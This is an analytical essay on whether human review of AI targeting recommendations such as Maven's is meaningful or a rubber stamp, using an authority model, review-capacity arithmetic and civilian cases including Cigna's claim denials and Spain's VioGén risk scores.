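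But software can diverge from a commander's aims even though it has no interests of its own. It optimises what its developers and users have specified, which may leave out something the commander wants. For instance, a commander choosing from Maven's ranking of strike units may want to save a particular munition for next week. If the ranking doesn't account for this, the top-ranked unit will sometimes be worth less to the commander than the best one available, just as a self-interested officer's recommendation would be. In the model, this gap lowers α. Because nobody intended the gap, the commander may not think to look for it.

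In the model, overload also has a benefit that is largely lost when the adviser is software. A human adviser works harder when the principal interferes less, because the adviser's work is then more likely to determine the outcome. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation always overloads its principal to some extent, to encourage initiative among subordinates. A targeting program runs the same search whether or not the colonel reads its output, so an overloaded colonel loses control and gets no extra effort in return.

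However, people adjust their own effort in response to the machine. In the model of Athey and colleagues, an organisation that needs human effort may prefer to invest less in the AI's reliability, so that the human still has a reason to investigate. In an account of their work, the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger of people ceasing to investigate to falling asleep at the wheel. It would be hard to persuade an army to buy a worse targeting system for this reason, but the model implies that an army should judge the system and its operators together.

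A more serious problem is that the model assumes an adviser who recognises when they know nothing and says so. Software often produces an answer anyway. An image model may label a lorry a launcher, and a language model can write a fluent summary of a report it has misread. In the cases in the last row of the table, nothing happened with a human adviser. If software always produces a proposal and the commander accepts it unchecked, the commander approves a baseless recommendation in those cases, which occur 2 per cent of the time when E is 0.8 and 9 per cent when E is 0.1. The system's real authority is then 1 − E, or 0.9 in the overloaded case, however poor its information.

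In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal also knows how good the adviser is, but a commander may be wrong about this. Suppose a commander thinks that e is 0.9, because the system performed that well in tests, but new camouflage has reduced it to 0.5. With α at 0.9, the true gain from checking has risen from 19 to 55, but the commander goes on checking as though it were still 19. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes continuously adjusting a system's authority as evidence about it accumulates. This would help only if accurate evidence arrives. Commanders who count every destroyed building as a correctly identified target will keep raising their estimate of e.

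Finally, the commander in the model accepts unchecked advice because following it is, on average, better than doing nothing. That is often reasonable for investment projects, but a strike on the wrong house is much worse than no strike. If such mistakes are common or grave enough, a commander who has no time to check should reject the advice. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that when some proposals would do real harm, even an uninformed principal can use formal authority to demand evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works only with what they call hard information, which the principal can verify at once. Unlike a confidence score, a recent photograph of the site comes close to this.

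### A working definition

Political philosophers usually say that a government has de facto authority when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has a right to rule. Software can control a decision without anyone believing it has a right to do so. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI decision support. It concludes that a system can acquire real authority, for instance by proposing the options, while managers keep the formal sign-off. A system's real authority depends on how its recommendation affects the decision.

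An adviser, whether a person or a system, is the **de facto decision-maker** on a question if someone else has the formal authority to settle it but would have followed a different recommendation had the adviser made one. This includes a recommendation that the person with formal authority would have rejected had they examined the evidence.

The last condition is needed because every useful adviser influences decisions. A careful commander who approves a strike on a warehouse might have approved a strike on a bridge instead if the staff had recommended it and made a strong case. The commander is still in control because they would have rejected a weak case for the bridge. If they would have approved the strike even on a weak case, the adviser would be in control.

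The definition applies to a particular question and can hold in a larger or smaller share of cases. It does not determine whether the deference was justified, since Raz's officer may be right to let software classify vehicles. A low number of refusals also does not show who decided, because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, advisers who expect a refusal may never make the proposal.

The real decision-maker may also be someone who works on the software. If an engineer lowers the score a building needs to appear on a target list, and officers approve the longer list as readily as the shorter one, the engineer has decided that more buildings will be attacked. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that companies supplying AI may keep more influence over it than they acknowledge, while its operators take a disproportionate share of the blame.

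In a clear case of advice becoming the decision, software gives an officer a list of forty addresses to bomb, each with a score but no evidence. The officer has ten minutes to review the list and approves every address. If a database error had replaced one address with the house next door, the officer would have approved that too, having nothing to compare it with, although a single photograph would have been enough to reject it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect evidence and objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. This officer can do little more than withhold a signature, so the software effectively determines which houses are hit, even though someone else decided that there would be a bombing mission.

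In a borderline case, an officer studies the evidence and decides to strike a launcher. Software then ranks the available aircraft, and headquarters requires a written reason from anyone who passes over the first choice. One night the officer knows that the top-ranked crew is exhausted, so the officer writes the reason and sends another crew. On most nights the officer sees nothing wrong with the first choice and accepts it, but would have accepted the second just as readily if the software had ranked it first.

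The officer decides whether to strike. The software's recommendation usually determines which aircraft goes, but the officer still rejects bad choices. If headquarters began to require three pages instead of a sentence to justify rejecting a recommendation, and the officer let an exhausted crew fly rather than write them, the software would in effect decide which aircraft to send, even though the software itself had not changed.

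## Telling a rubber stamp from justified trust

An officer who approves forty addresses in ten minutes without seeing any evidence is plainly not checking them. Most approvals are harder to judge. An officer who signs within a minute may be careless or may have good reason to trust the software, and the signature doesn't show which.

An approval is a **rubber stamp** if the person would have given it whether or not the recommendation was sound. A recommendation is sound if the evidence available at the time supports it, even if it turns out badly. A strike based on an unsound recommendation can still hit a missile launcher by luck. Speed is not part of the definition, so a reviewer who spends an hour on a file is still rubber-stamping it if nothing in the file could have led them to refuse.

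### Other ways to approve without checking everything

**Justified deference** means accepting advice without redoing the work, on good evidence that the adviser is reliable in cases of this kind. Raz's argument for authority supports such deference. An officer who defers for good reason will approve the occasional bad recommendation, just as a rubber-stamping officer would. The two act differently when the system gets worse. If tests show that the software has started to confuse launchers with lorries, only the officer who deferred for good reason will stop deferring.

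**Spot-checking** means examining a sample and approving the rest unread. Suppose a team receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsound, and checks 100 at random. It will find about five unsound ones, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent. The team gets a fair idea of how often the software is wrong, but about 45 unsound recommendations remain among the 900 that nobody read. Spot-checking protects people only if the team stops approving recommendations and checks the rest when the sample is bad.

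A commander can also **approve a class of cases in advance**, for example by ordering that troops may fire on any launcher preparing to fire inside a certain area. The commander has made a real decision about the rule, but someone still has to decide whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher. If software labels the vehicles and an officer confirms every label without reading it, the software determines which vehicles the troops hit under the commander's rule.

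### Why the approval rate doesn't settle it

Two very different reviewers can have the same approval rate, which is often the first thing people check when they suspect rubber-stamping. Suppose both reviewers receive the same 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsound. If one reads the evidence carefully and rejects those 50, while the other rejects 50 at random to look independent, both have an approval rate of 95%.

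| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound recommendations rejected (of 50) | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Sound recommendations rejected (of 950) | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Unsound recommendations approved | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

A lower approval rate would not prove independent judgement either. A reviewer who rejected 300 of 1,000 recommendations at random would approve only 70 per cent, but would catch about 15 of the 50 unsound recommendations and block about 285 sound ones.

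The approval rate also depends on the software. If a better version made only five unsound recommendations in 1,000, and the careful reviewer still caught the same share, the rate would rise to nearly 99 per cent. An auditor who looked only at that figure might think the reviewer had become lazy.

Something similar happened in Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result but rarely did. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others used its result as part of a broader assessment. Some managers discouraged or banned changes, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The staff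 who rarely changed results therefore included people who trusted the algorithm, people who used their own judgement and people who were not allowed to make changes.

A better measure is how much more often a reviewer rejects unsound recommendations than sound ones:

discrimination = (share of unsound recommendations rejected) − (share of sound recommendations rejected).

The careful reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the unsound recommendations and about 1 per cent of the sound ones, a difference of 79 percentage points. The random reviewer rejects 5 per cent of each, so the difference is zero. Psychologists use a similar approach, signal detection theory, to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

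*EduPanel* (2026) tested this by having experts review an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the assessment was correct (17 per cent) as when it contained an error (21 per cent). They noticed many mistakes without acting on them, so an army would need to measure its officers' final decisions as well as their doubts.

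Other results look more like the random reviewer's. In an experiment the EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared a judge's bail decisions with and without recommendations based on a risk score. The recommendations did not significantly improve the decisions, and the ones the judge overrode were not necessarily the wrong ones.

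### Why this is hard to measure in war

Calculating either share requires knowing which recommendations were unsound. *EduPanel* met this requirement by planting the errors. In war, a strike often destroys the evidence. Investigators may be unable to reach a collapsed house while the fighting continues, and may never learn who was inside. They usually know even less about rejected recommendations. If an officer refuses to strike a warehouse, the army may never find out whether it was being used as a clinic or a missile store.

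An army could ask independent analysts to re-examine a random sample of files without telling them what the officer had decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The analysts would judge whether the evidence supported each recommendation, so they would not need to know what the strike had hit. But if the file omits the clinic, they will probably miss it too. The sample may also contain few unsound recommendations. If there are only five in 100 files, one more or one fewer catch changes the share the officer caught by 20 percentage points.

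### Cigna's medical reviewers

Civilian organisations leave better records. In many American states, a health insurer's doctors must review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness and flags any mismatch. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said signing off a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

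These figures are more informative than an approval rate because they show whether the doctors had time to read the files. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the file could not have affected a typical denial. According to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, Cigna's targets in early 2022 gave doctors four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to authorise an expensive treatment in advance, and some complained that this was too little time to do it properly.

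Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended the system differently. He said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that the list cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. His argument may justify using the list to approve a class of cases in advance, but not presenting each denial as a doctor's judgement. One patient received a letter, signed by a Cigna doctor, refusing to pay for a blood test because it was not "medically necessary". He kept appealing, and seven months after the test an outside doctor found it had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5 per cent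 of patients to appeal, so most such mistakes would never come to light.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. A judge later ruled partly for Cigna but left the patients a narrow opening to continue, as Hilton reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. According to a *Joint Stipulation* filed in August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

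### Spanish police and VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. An officer answers a set of questions, 35 in the version used in 2022, and the program returns a risk level that helps determine how much protection she receives. Officers can overrule the program, but they accept its scores about 95 per cent of the time, officials said in a New York Times investigation that The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

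Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* also gives the figure of 95 per cent and concludes that an algorithm is making the decision. That may be true, but the figure alone does not establish it, because the police could be changing the right 5 per cent, like the careful reviewer.

The scores were sometimes badly wrong. About 8 per cent of women whom the program rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk, reported further harm. The Times also found risk scores for 98 women who were later killed, and the program had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The interior ministry replied that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, or involved a different partner. It credited VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40 to 15 per cent of cases.

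Neither side's figures show whether officers could have caught the mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to know whether the women whose scores officers raised were in more danger than those whose scores they accepted. Even this comparison could mislead, because a woman with a higher score gets more protection, which may prevent the attack that would have shown the officer was right to raise it.

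The ministry turned down Eticas' offers of an internal audit. It dismissed the group's external audit for relying on 31 interviews when police had carried out more than five million assessments, according to an elDiario.es article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The criticism of the sample is fair, but the ministry has the data needed to provide a better sample.

One case gives more direct evidence of how the scores influenced decisions. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman at negligible risk after her husband punched and choked her. A judge was meant to be a further check on the police assessment, but refused her a restraining order the next day, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state.

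Spain has since changed the system to a new version, announced in January 2025, that can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). In October 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review because the program rated only 1 per cent of active cases as high or extreme risk, as López Quiroga reported in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (2026). Like the 95 per cent figure, this one does not show how many women were in great danger.

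In November, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over records of the system's technical faults, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026). The ministry has studied dozens of murders and attempted murders and is now preparing another way of assessing risk, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026).

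### What carries over to targeting

An army can use a test based on Cigna's figures even when it never learns the truth about a target. If its software records how long each officer had the evidence open, the army can identify approvals that came too quickly for the evidence to have mattered. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, mentions accounts of people in Gaza appearing to "rubber stamp" targets within seconds. The test can't show that slower approvals were based on the evidence, because an officer can keep a file open for ten minutes without learning anything.

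The Escarraman case is a warning about chains of approval. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each approve a proposed target. If the lawyer and the commander both rely on the analyst's acceptance of a software label, at most one of the three has checked the label.

Mistakes probably also come to light less often in war. Cigna's patients could appeal, and a woman in Spain could go back to the police. People killed in a mistaken strike cannot complain, and survivors may have no way to reach the army that carried it out.

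### When the software is usually right

Defenders of AI advisers can reply that it is dangerous to be suspicious of officers for approving an adviser's advice. If an adviser is very accurate, people should follow it nearly always, and officers who reject its advice to prove their independence will get people killed. For example, if an officer wrongly spares a launcher, it may fire on a town an hour later.

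A simple calculation supports them. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 99 per cent of the time, an officer working alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 108 times, with the software right in 99 of those cases and the officer in nine. An officer who always overrode the software when they disagreed would correct nine of its mistakes and introduce 99 of their own.

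There is also evidence that people reject too much good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions in areas such as cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected its advice in 66 per cent of the cases where it was right and 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, which is not much better than ignoring it all.

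The defenders are right that a high approval rate can be a sign of good judgement. But their calculation depends on the software being 99 per cent accurate in the case the officer is looking at, and an average across all cases doesn't establish that. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases are vehicles in open desert, where the software makes one mistake, and the other 100 are buildings in a city, where it makes nine. The software is then right in 99 per cent of all cases, but in only 91 per cent of those in the city.

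If the officer is still right 90 per cent of the time there, the two will disagree about 17 times, with the software right in about nine of those cases and the officer in about eight. If striking a home by mistake is much worse than sparing a real target, the officer should refuse to strike whenever the software recommends a strike and the officer disagrees.

An officer therefore needs recent evidence from cases of the same kind to justify deferring to the software, because new camouflage or a software update can make old test results misleading. The software may not warn the officer either, since according to the EDPS, systems may carry on even when they detect high uncertainty.

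Overall accuracy can also hide which mistakes people are making. Berger and colleagues tested an alternative in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks any tie. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate in cases where the AI was wrong. An army that mainly wants to avoid mistaken strikes might reasonably prefer giving people the AI's advice, despite its lower overall accuracy.

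Defenders could still object that nobody demands this much evidence about human analysts, whose error rates armies may not know either. That is a good reason to test analysts and software on the same cases, but it doesn't justify trusting untested software, which can repeat one mistake across thousands of targets before anyone notices.

Where the evidence is good, an army can reasonably let officers approve almost everything, but it should then stop counting their signatures as a safeguard. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it operated on its own. For the vehicles in the desert, that would mean testing the software as strictly as if no officer would review its results. The officers could then spend their time on the buildings in the city.

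## Whether speed and volume empty human review

Many critics of military AI doubt that officers will have time to spend on the difficult buildings. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that when systems produce recommendations faster than people can question them, human judgement becomes a procedure with little thought behind it. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, adds that long target lists endanger careful review even when no weapon is autonomous. The full argument has five steps.

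1. A proper check of a recommendation takes a minimum amount of time.
2. Software produces recommendations faster than reviewers can check them.
3. The organisation will not let the excess wait or lapse.
4. Reviewers therefore shorten the check instead of rejecting what they have no time to examine.
5. Approval then stops depending on whether the recommendation is sound.

According to this argument, the number of recommendations is enough to make officers' approvals a formality, even if the officers are diligent and keep the right to refuse. An army could therefore ruin its own review by buying software that produces recommendations faster.

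Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the first two steps as an inequality. Let V be the number of items that arrive in a given period, L the reviewer time that each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Real review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

Naito mainly discusses patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI makes it easy to submit more work than anyone can read. He calls the inequality a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated. It is still convenient for testing the argument on a targeting cell, because the US Army has supplied some of the numbers.

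### The arithmetic of 1,000 decisions an hour

The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, confirms that the corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people. It adds that army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions both to choose and to dismiss targets.

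A cell of 20 people with 1,000 decisions to review in an hour has 72 seconds of one person's time for each. If a proper check takes one person ten minutes, each person can do six an hour and the cell can do 120. This is the cell's **review capacity**, the number of recommendations a team can properly check in a given time. Either the other 880 go unchecked, or all 1,000 get about an eighth of the attention they need. Checking every one properly within the hour would take 167 people.

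Seventy-two seconds is still more than the 20 seconds per target that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had in Gaza, an account that Kahn and colleagues think was probably wrong. But the 72-second figure divides 1,000 decisions among 20 people, and those two numbers may not belong together. The 1,000 decisions are a goal for firing units, and Probasco does not say these 20 people achieved it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as helping "a commander" process that many. A commander who personally made every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

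The calculation also counts all 20 people as full-time reviewers. If only five of them review while the others run the sensors and talk to the firing units, each decision gets 18 seconds, and the cell can properly check 30 an hour. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer must each spend ten minutes on every target, even 20 full-time reviewers can finish only 40 targets an hour.

Quick dismissals leave more time for the other recommendations. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are obviously worthless, such as tractors labelled as tanks, and that a person can dismiss each in ten seconds. This takes 9,000 seconds and leaves 63,000 for the remaining 100, or ten and a half minutes each. On these assumptions, the same 20 people could meet the Army's goal and still check every proposed strike properly. We therefore can't tell from the 72-second figure whether human review is adequate without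 knowing how many of the decisions are strikes and how long a proper check takes.

### How long a proper check takes

People get worse at difficult judgements when they are rushed. In *The PERFORM Study*, doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology answered clinical questions without machine advice. They got 73.2 per cent right with unlimited time and 49.6 per cent right under a time limit. Some of the drop came from harder questions, but adjusting for difficulty raised accuracy under the time limit only to 56.5 per cent.

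The minimum time a person needs for review is harder to establish. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. ARI argues that people cannot form even a basic picture of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. But one of the two studies it cites measured how long drivers need to take in a traffic scene. A person may be able to see that a road is blocked in five seconds, but finding out who lives in a house takes longer. ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum that does not guarantee meaningful oversight.

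The time needed varies with the target. An analyst may need only a few seconds to confirm that a box drawn on an image of open desert contains a tank, but finding out what a warehouse is used for can take days. The time also varies with the software, which gives defenders a strong reply. Cukor estimated that before Maven his analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If the same share applied to a ten-minute check, the judgement itself would take 18 seconds. Software that did all the gathering would then let 20 people check 4,000 recommendations an hour without thinking any less about each.

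Others who have studied Maven share this optimism. CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigour. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue that similar software for planning air operations would take over tedious mechanical work and free staff for tasks that require human judgement.

However, Cukor was describing analysts' work in general, not the check on a proposed target. Gathering data may also have left his analysts too little time for analysis, in which case 18 seconds would be too short. And some of the gathering was useful, because an analyst who fetches reports from two systems may notice that they conflict about what a building is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers who learned to double-check their information may stop doing so if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". Cutting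 clerical work speeds up a check without weakening it only if someone still reads what the software has gathered.

### Whether recommendations outrun reviewers

Staff can check targets before the day of the strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle for planned American air operations, in which staff lock the target list 36 hours before aircraft carry out the plan. Before a war, staff may have had months. Twenty reviewers who together checked 120 targets an hour would get through 1,000 in less than nine hours. The number of strikes on the first day of a campaign, such as the 1,000 or more that the United States reported in Iran, is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone spent checking the targets.

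Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* argues, against the critics, that AI has sped up the combining of intelligence while analysts, lawyers and commanders continue to review the targets. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks people no longer review them, but it does not address critics concerned about volume, who accept that the reviewers are present and question how much time they have.

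Early checks also go out of date, so someone has to check the target again shortly before the strike. The second check can be quicker because the reviewer only needs to know what has changed. But a missile launcher that a drone found that morning has had no earlier check, so its review can't be shortened this way.

Armies can also add reviewers. GZERO Media (2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and can now process 5,000. Checking each of the 5,000 for ten minutes would take 833 hours of work a day, or 35 people on duty around the clock. The US military could easily find that many people. It may not want to, because a 20-person cell that matches a 2,000-person one is attractive for its small size, and each added reviewer reduces the saving in staff.

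Naito doubts that hiring can keep up with the workload for long. In his model, the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity, so the workload eventually overtakes capacity however many reviewers there are at the start. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once gains the institution only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the workload helps far more.

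But he restricts this result to institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as a patent office. He exempts AI-assisted diagnosis in a hospital with a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its own caseload, so its reviewers may be able to keep pace.

An attacking army is more like the hospital, because it controls the length of its target list by setting the score a building needs to appear on it. An army under attack is more like the patent office, because an enemy who launches 500 drones determines how many decisions the defenders face. The argument's second step is therefore strongest in air defence. In an offensive campaign, recommendations arrive faster than people can review them only if commanders choose a low threshold and a fast pace, and they can change both.

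### Whether the excess can wait

Armies have long collected more information than they could use and left much of it unreviewed, including drone video before Maven. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Other institutions openly turn work away. Naito mentions a large online archive of scientific papers that in 2026 began to limit each submitter to two papers a month.

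A recommendation is harder to ignore than unwatched video. Once software has labelled a building as a missile store, a commander who ignores the label may later have to explain a missile that came from that building. If an army also measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting, as Marijan fears, an unread list of recommended targets looks like a failure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect pressure from senior leaders, who may see how quickly the software moves information and underestimate how many people and how much time the difficult judgements still require.

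Their own proposals could use up the spare time. Planners now need 12 to 18 hours to assign aircraft and crews to targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think better software could cut this to a few hours, which would let the military shorten the 72-hour cycle and add new targets after the list is locked. This would help the military because a new target would no longer have to wait for a later plan, but a shorter cycle would also take away the hours reviewers could use to catch up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge part of the problem when they write that faster processes seldom help much unless armies also adapt validation and human oversight.

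For fixed sites, then, a headquarters can choose whether targets its staff have not had time to check should wait. It could order that any unchecked building move to the next day's list, delaying any strike by a day. It cannot do this for a launcher on a road, which may be gone within minutes. Waiting then amounts to letting the target go, and a commander will sometimes have good reason to refuse to wait.

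### What people do when time is short

When reviewers receive more recommendations than they can examine and cannot postpone any, they can either give each one less attention or reject those they have no time to examine. The argument that speed and volume empty human review assumes that reviewers will keep approving recommendations.

Naito cites research on US patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid. This is good evidence for the argument because it comes from professionals doing their ordinary work, and the shortage of time made them more lenient.

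*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when people receive many requests for approval and begin to approve by reflex, perhaps long before any accident reveals the problem. Manson describes something similar in an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had picked them. This is only one case, and accepting a possible target does not authorise a strike, although later reviewers may rely on his acceptance.

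Researchers have also tested time pressure directly. The belief that it makes people rely more on machines is common enough that *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, used it to validate the measure. In that study, 20 people had one hour for a coding task and another 20 had four hours, and a good measure was expected to show more reliance in the one-hour group. Two recent experiments on judging images give the belief some support, but not enough to show that speed empties human review.

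In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults whether two photographs showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

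With two seconds to look, participants changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of cases, compared with 14.8 per cent when they had ten. On their own, they were right about 63 per cent of the time after two seconds and about 68 per cent after ten. People in a hurry therefore had more mistakes to correct and better reason to take the system's advice, so the extra changes need not mean that they had stopped thinking. With the advice, they were right 78 per cent of the time after two seconds and 80 per cent after ten, which narrowed the gap from about five percentage points to about two.

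The more important test is how participants responded when the system was wrong. Their accuracy fell by 44 per cent after they saw its verdict in the two-second condition, and by 31 per cent in the ten-second condition. This fits the argument, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

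In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimates beside them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

The researchers measured reliance by how far each person moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. A score of 0 means that they ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. In each condition, people gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7 per cent, but the average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19.

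There were so few mistakes that the increase in their size is more a warning than a firm result. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that a pathologist's time pressure usually comes from a backlog of cases rather than an on-screen clock. The same is true of a targeting cell. Neither experiment tested how a reviewer's attention holds up after the five-hundredth recommendation of the day, which may matter more than the seconds allowed for each one.

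Some experiments have instead found that people rely less on machines when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one by Cao and colleagues in which people made a decision first and then saw an AI's recommendation. They were more likely to switch to the recommendation when they had more time. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study that also found less reliance on machines when time was critical.

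One possible explanation is that weighing advice also takes time, so a hurried person may stick with whichever answer came first, their own or the machine's. If so, Maven's users are in the more worrying position, because the software has usually drawn its yellow box before the analyst looks at the picture.

More time does not guarantee a better check either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to accept wrong advice more often. The result was only a trend, but it suggests that a minimum delay such as ARI's gives people time to think without ensuring that they use it to question the machine's advice.

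The argument's last step goes further than these experiments allow, because time pressure weakened people's checks without making approval automatic. If the people matching faces had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 92.3 per cent of the time. With only two seconds to look, they still used their own judgement, and wrongly overruled the system so often that they were right only 78 per cent of the time.

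Weaker review can do a lot of harm when the number of recommendations rises, even if a smaller share of them are unsound. Suppose a team receives 100 recommendations a day, of which 10 are unsound, and catches eight, so two get through. The army then buys better software that produces 1,000 recommendations a day with half the error rate, so 50 are unsound. The hurried reviewers now catch only 40 per cent of these, and 30 get through each day instead of two.

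The army has more accurate software, and its reviewers catch more than twice as many mistakes as before, yet 15 times as many unsound strikes go ahead. Naito observes that institutions react to the errors they find, so a commander who counted the reviewers' catches might conclude that the review was improving. The army is also hitting about ten times as many real targets, which may justify the extra mistakes in some wars. But somebody should decide whether it does, and a commander could not tell from the number of catches that there was anything to decide.

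### When silence means yes

The best reason to doubt that overloaded people approve whatever a machine suggests is that doctors often override warnings from their software. Hospital prescribing software warns them about drug interactions and allergies, often many times a day. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Researchers call this **alert fatigue**. Ignoring the alerts was often sensible because many did not matter for the patient concerned, but a tired doctor may also dismiss one that does.

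The overloaded examiners approved more applications, while the overloaded doctors ignored the alerts. In both cases, people short of time tended towards the response that took the least work, which probably explains the difference better than their characters do. American law entitles an applicant to a patent unless there are grounds for refusing it, and an examiner who refuses has to explain why, so granting the patent is less work. A doctor who heeds an alert has to stop and reconsider the prescription, while one who dismisses it can carry on.

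For a targeting system, much depends on the **default**, what happens if nobody responds. ARI distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose approval the system must wait for, from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that acts unless stopped. These are levels five and six on the ten-level scale of automation. The two arrangements may produce almost the same strikes when reviewers have plenty of time, but they produce very different ones when reviewers are overloaded.

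The 20 people in the earlier example properly check 120 of the 1,000 recommendations in an hour and never reach the other 880. In this hypothetical case, 50 of the 1,000 are unsound, spread evenly, and the reviewers catch 80 per cent of the unsound ones they check and wrongly reject 1 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Silence means refusal | Silence means approval |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes after a check | 114 | 114 |
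| Strikes without a check | 0 | 880 |
| Unsound strikes | About 1 | About 45 |
| Sound strikes that do not happen | About 837 | About 1 |

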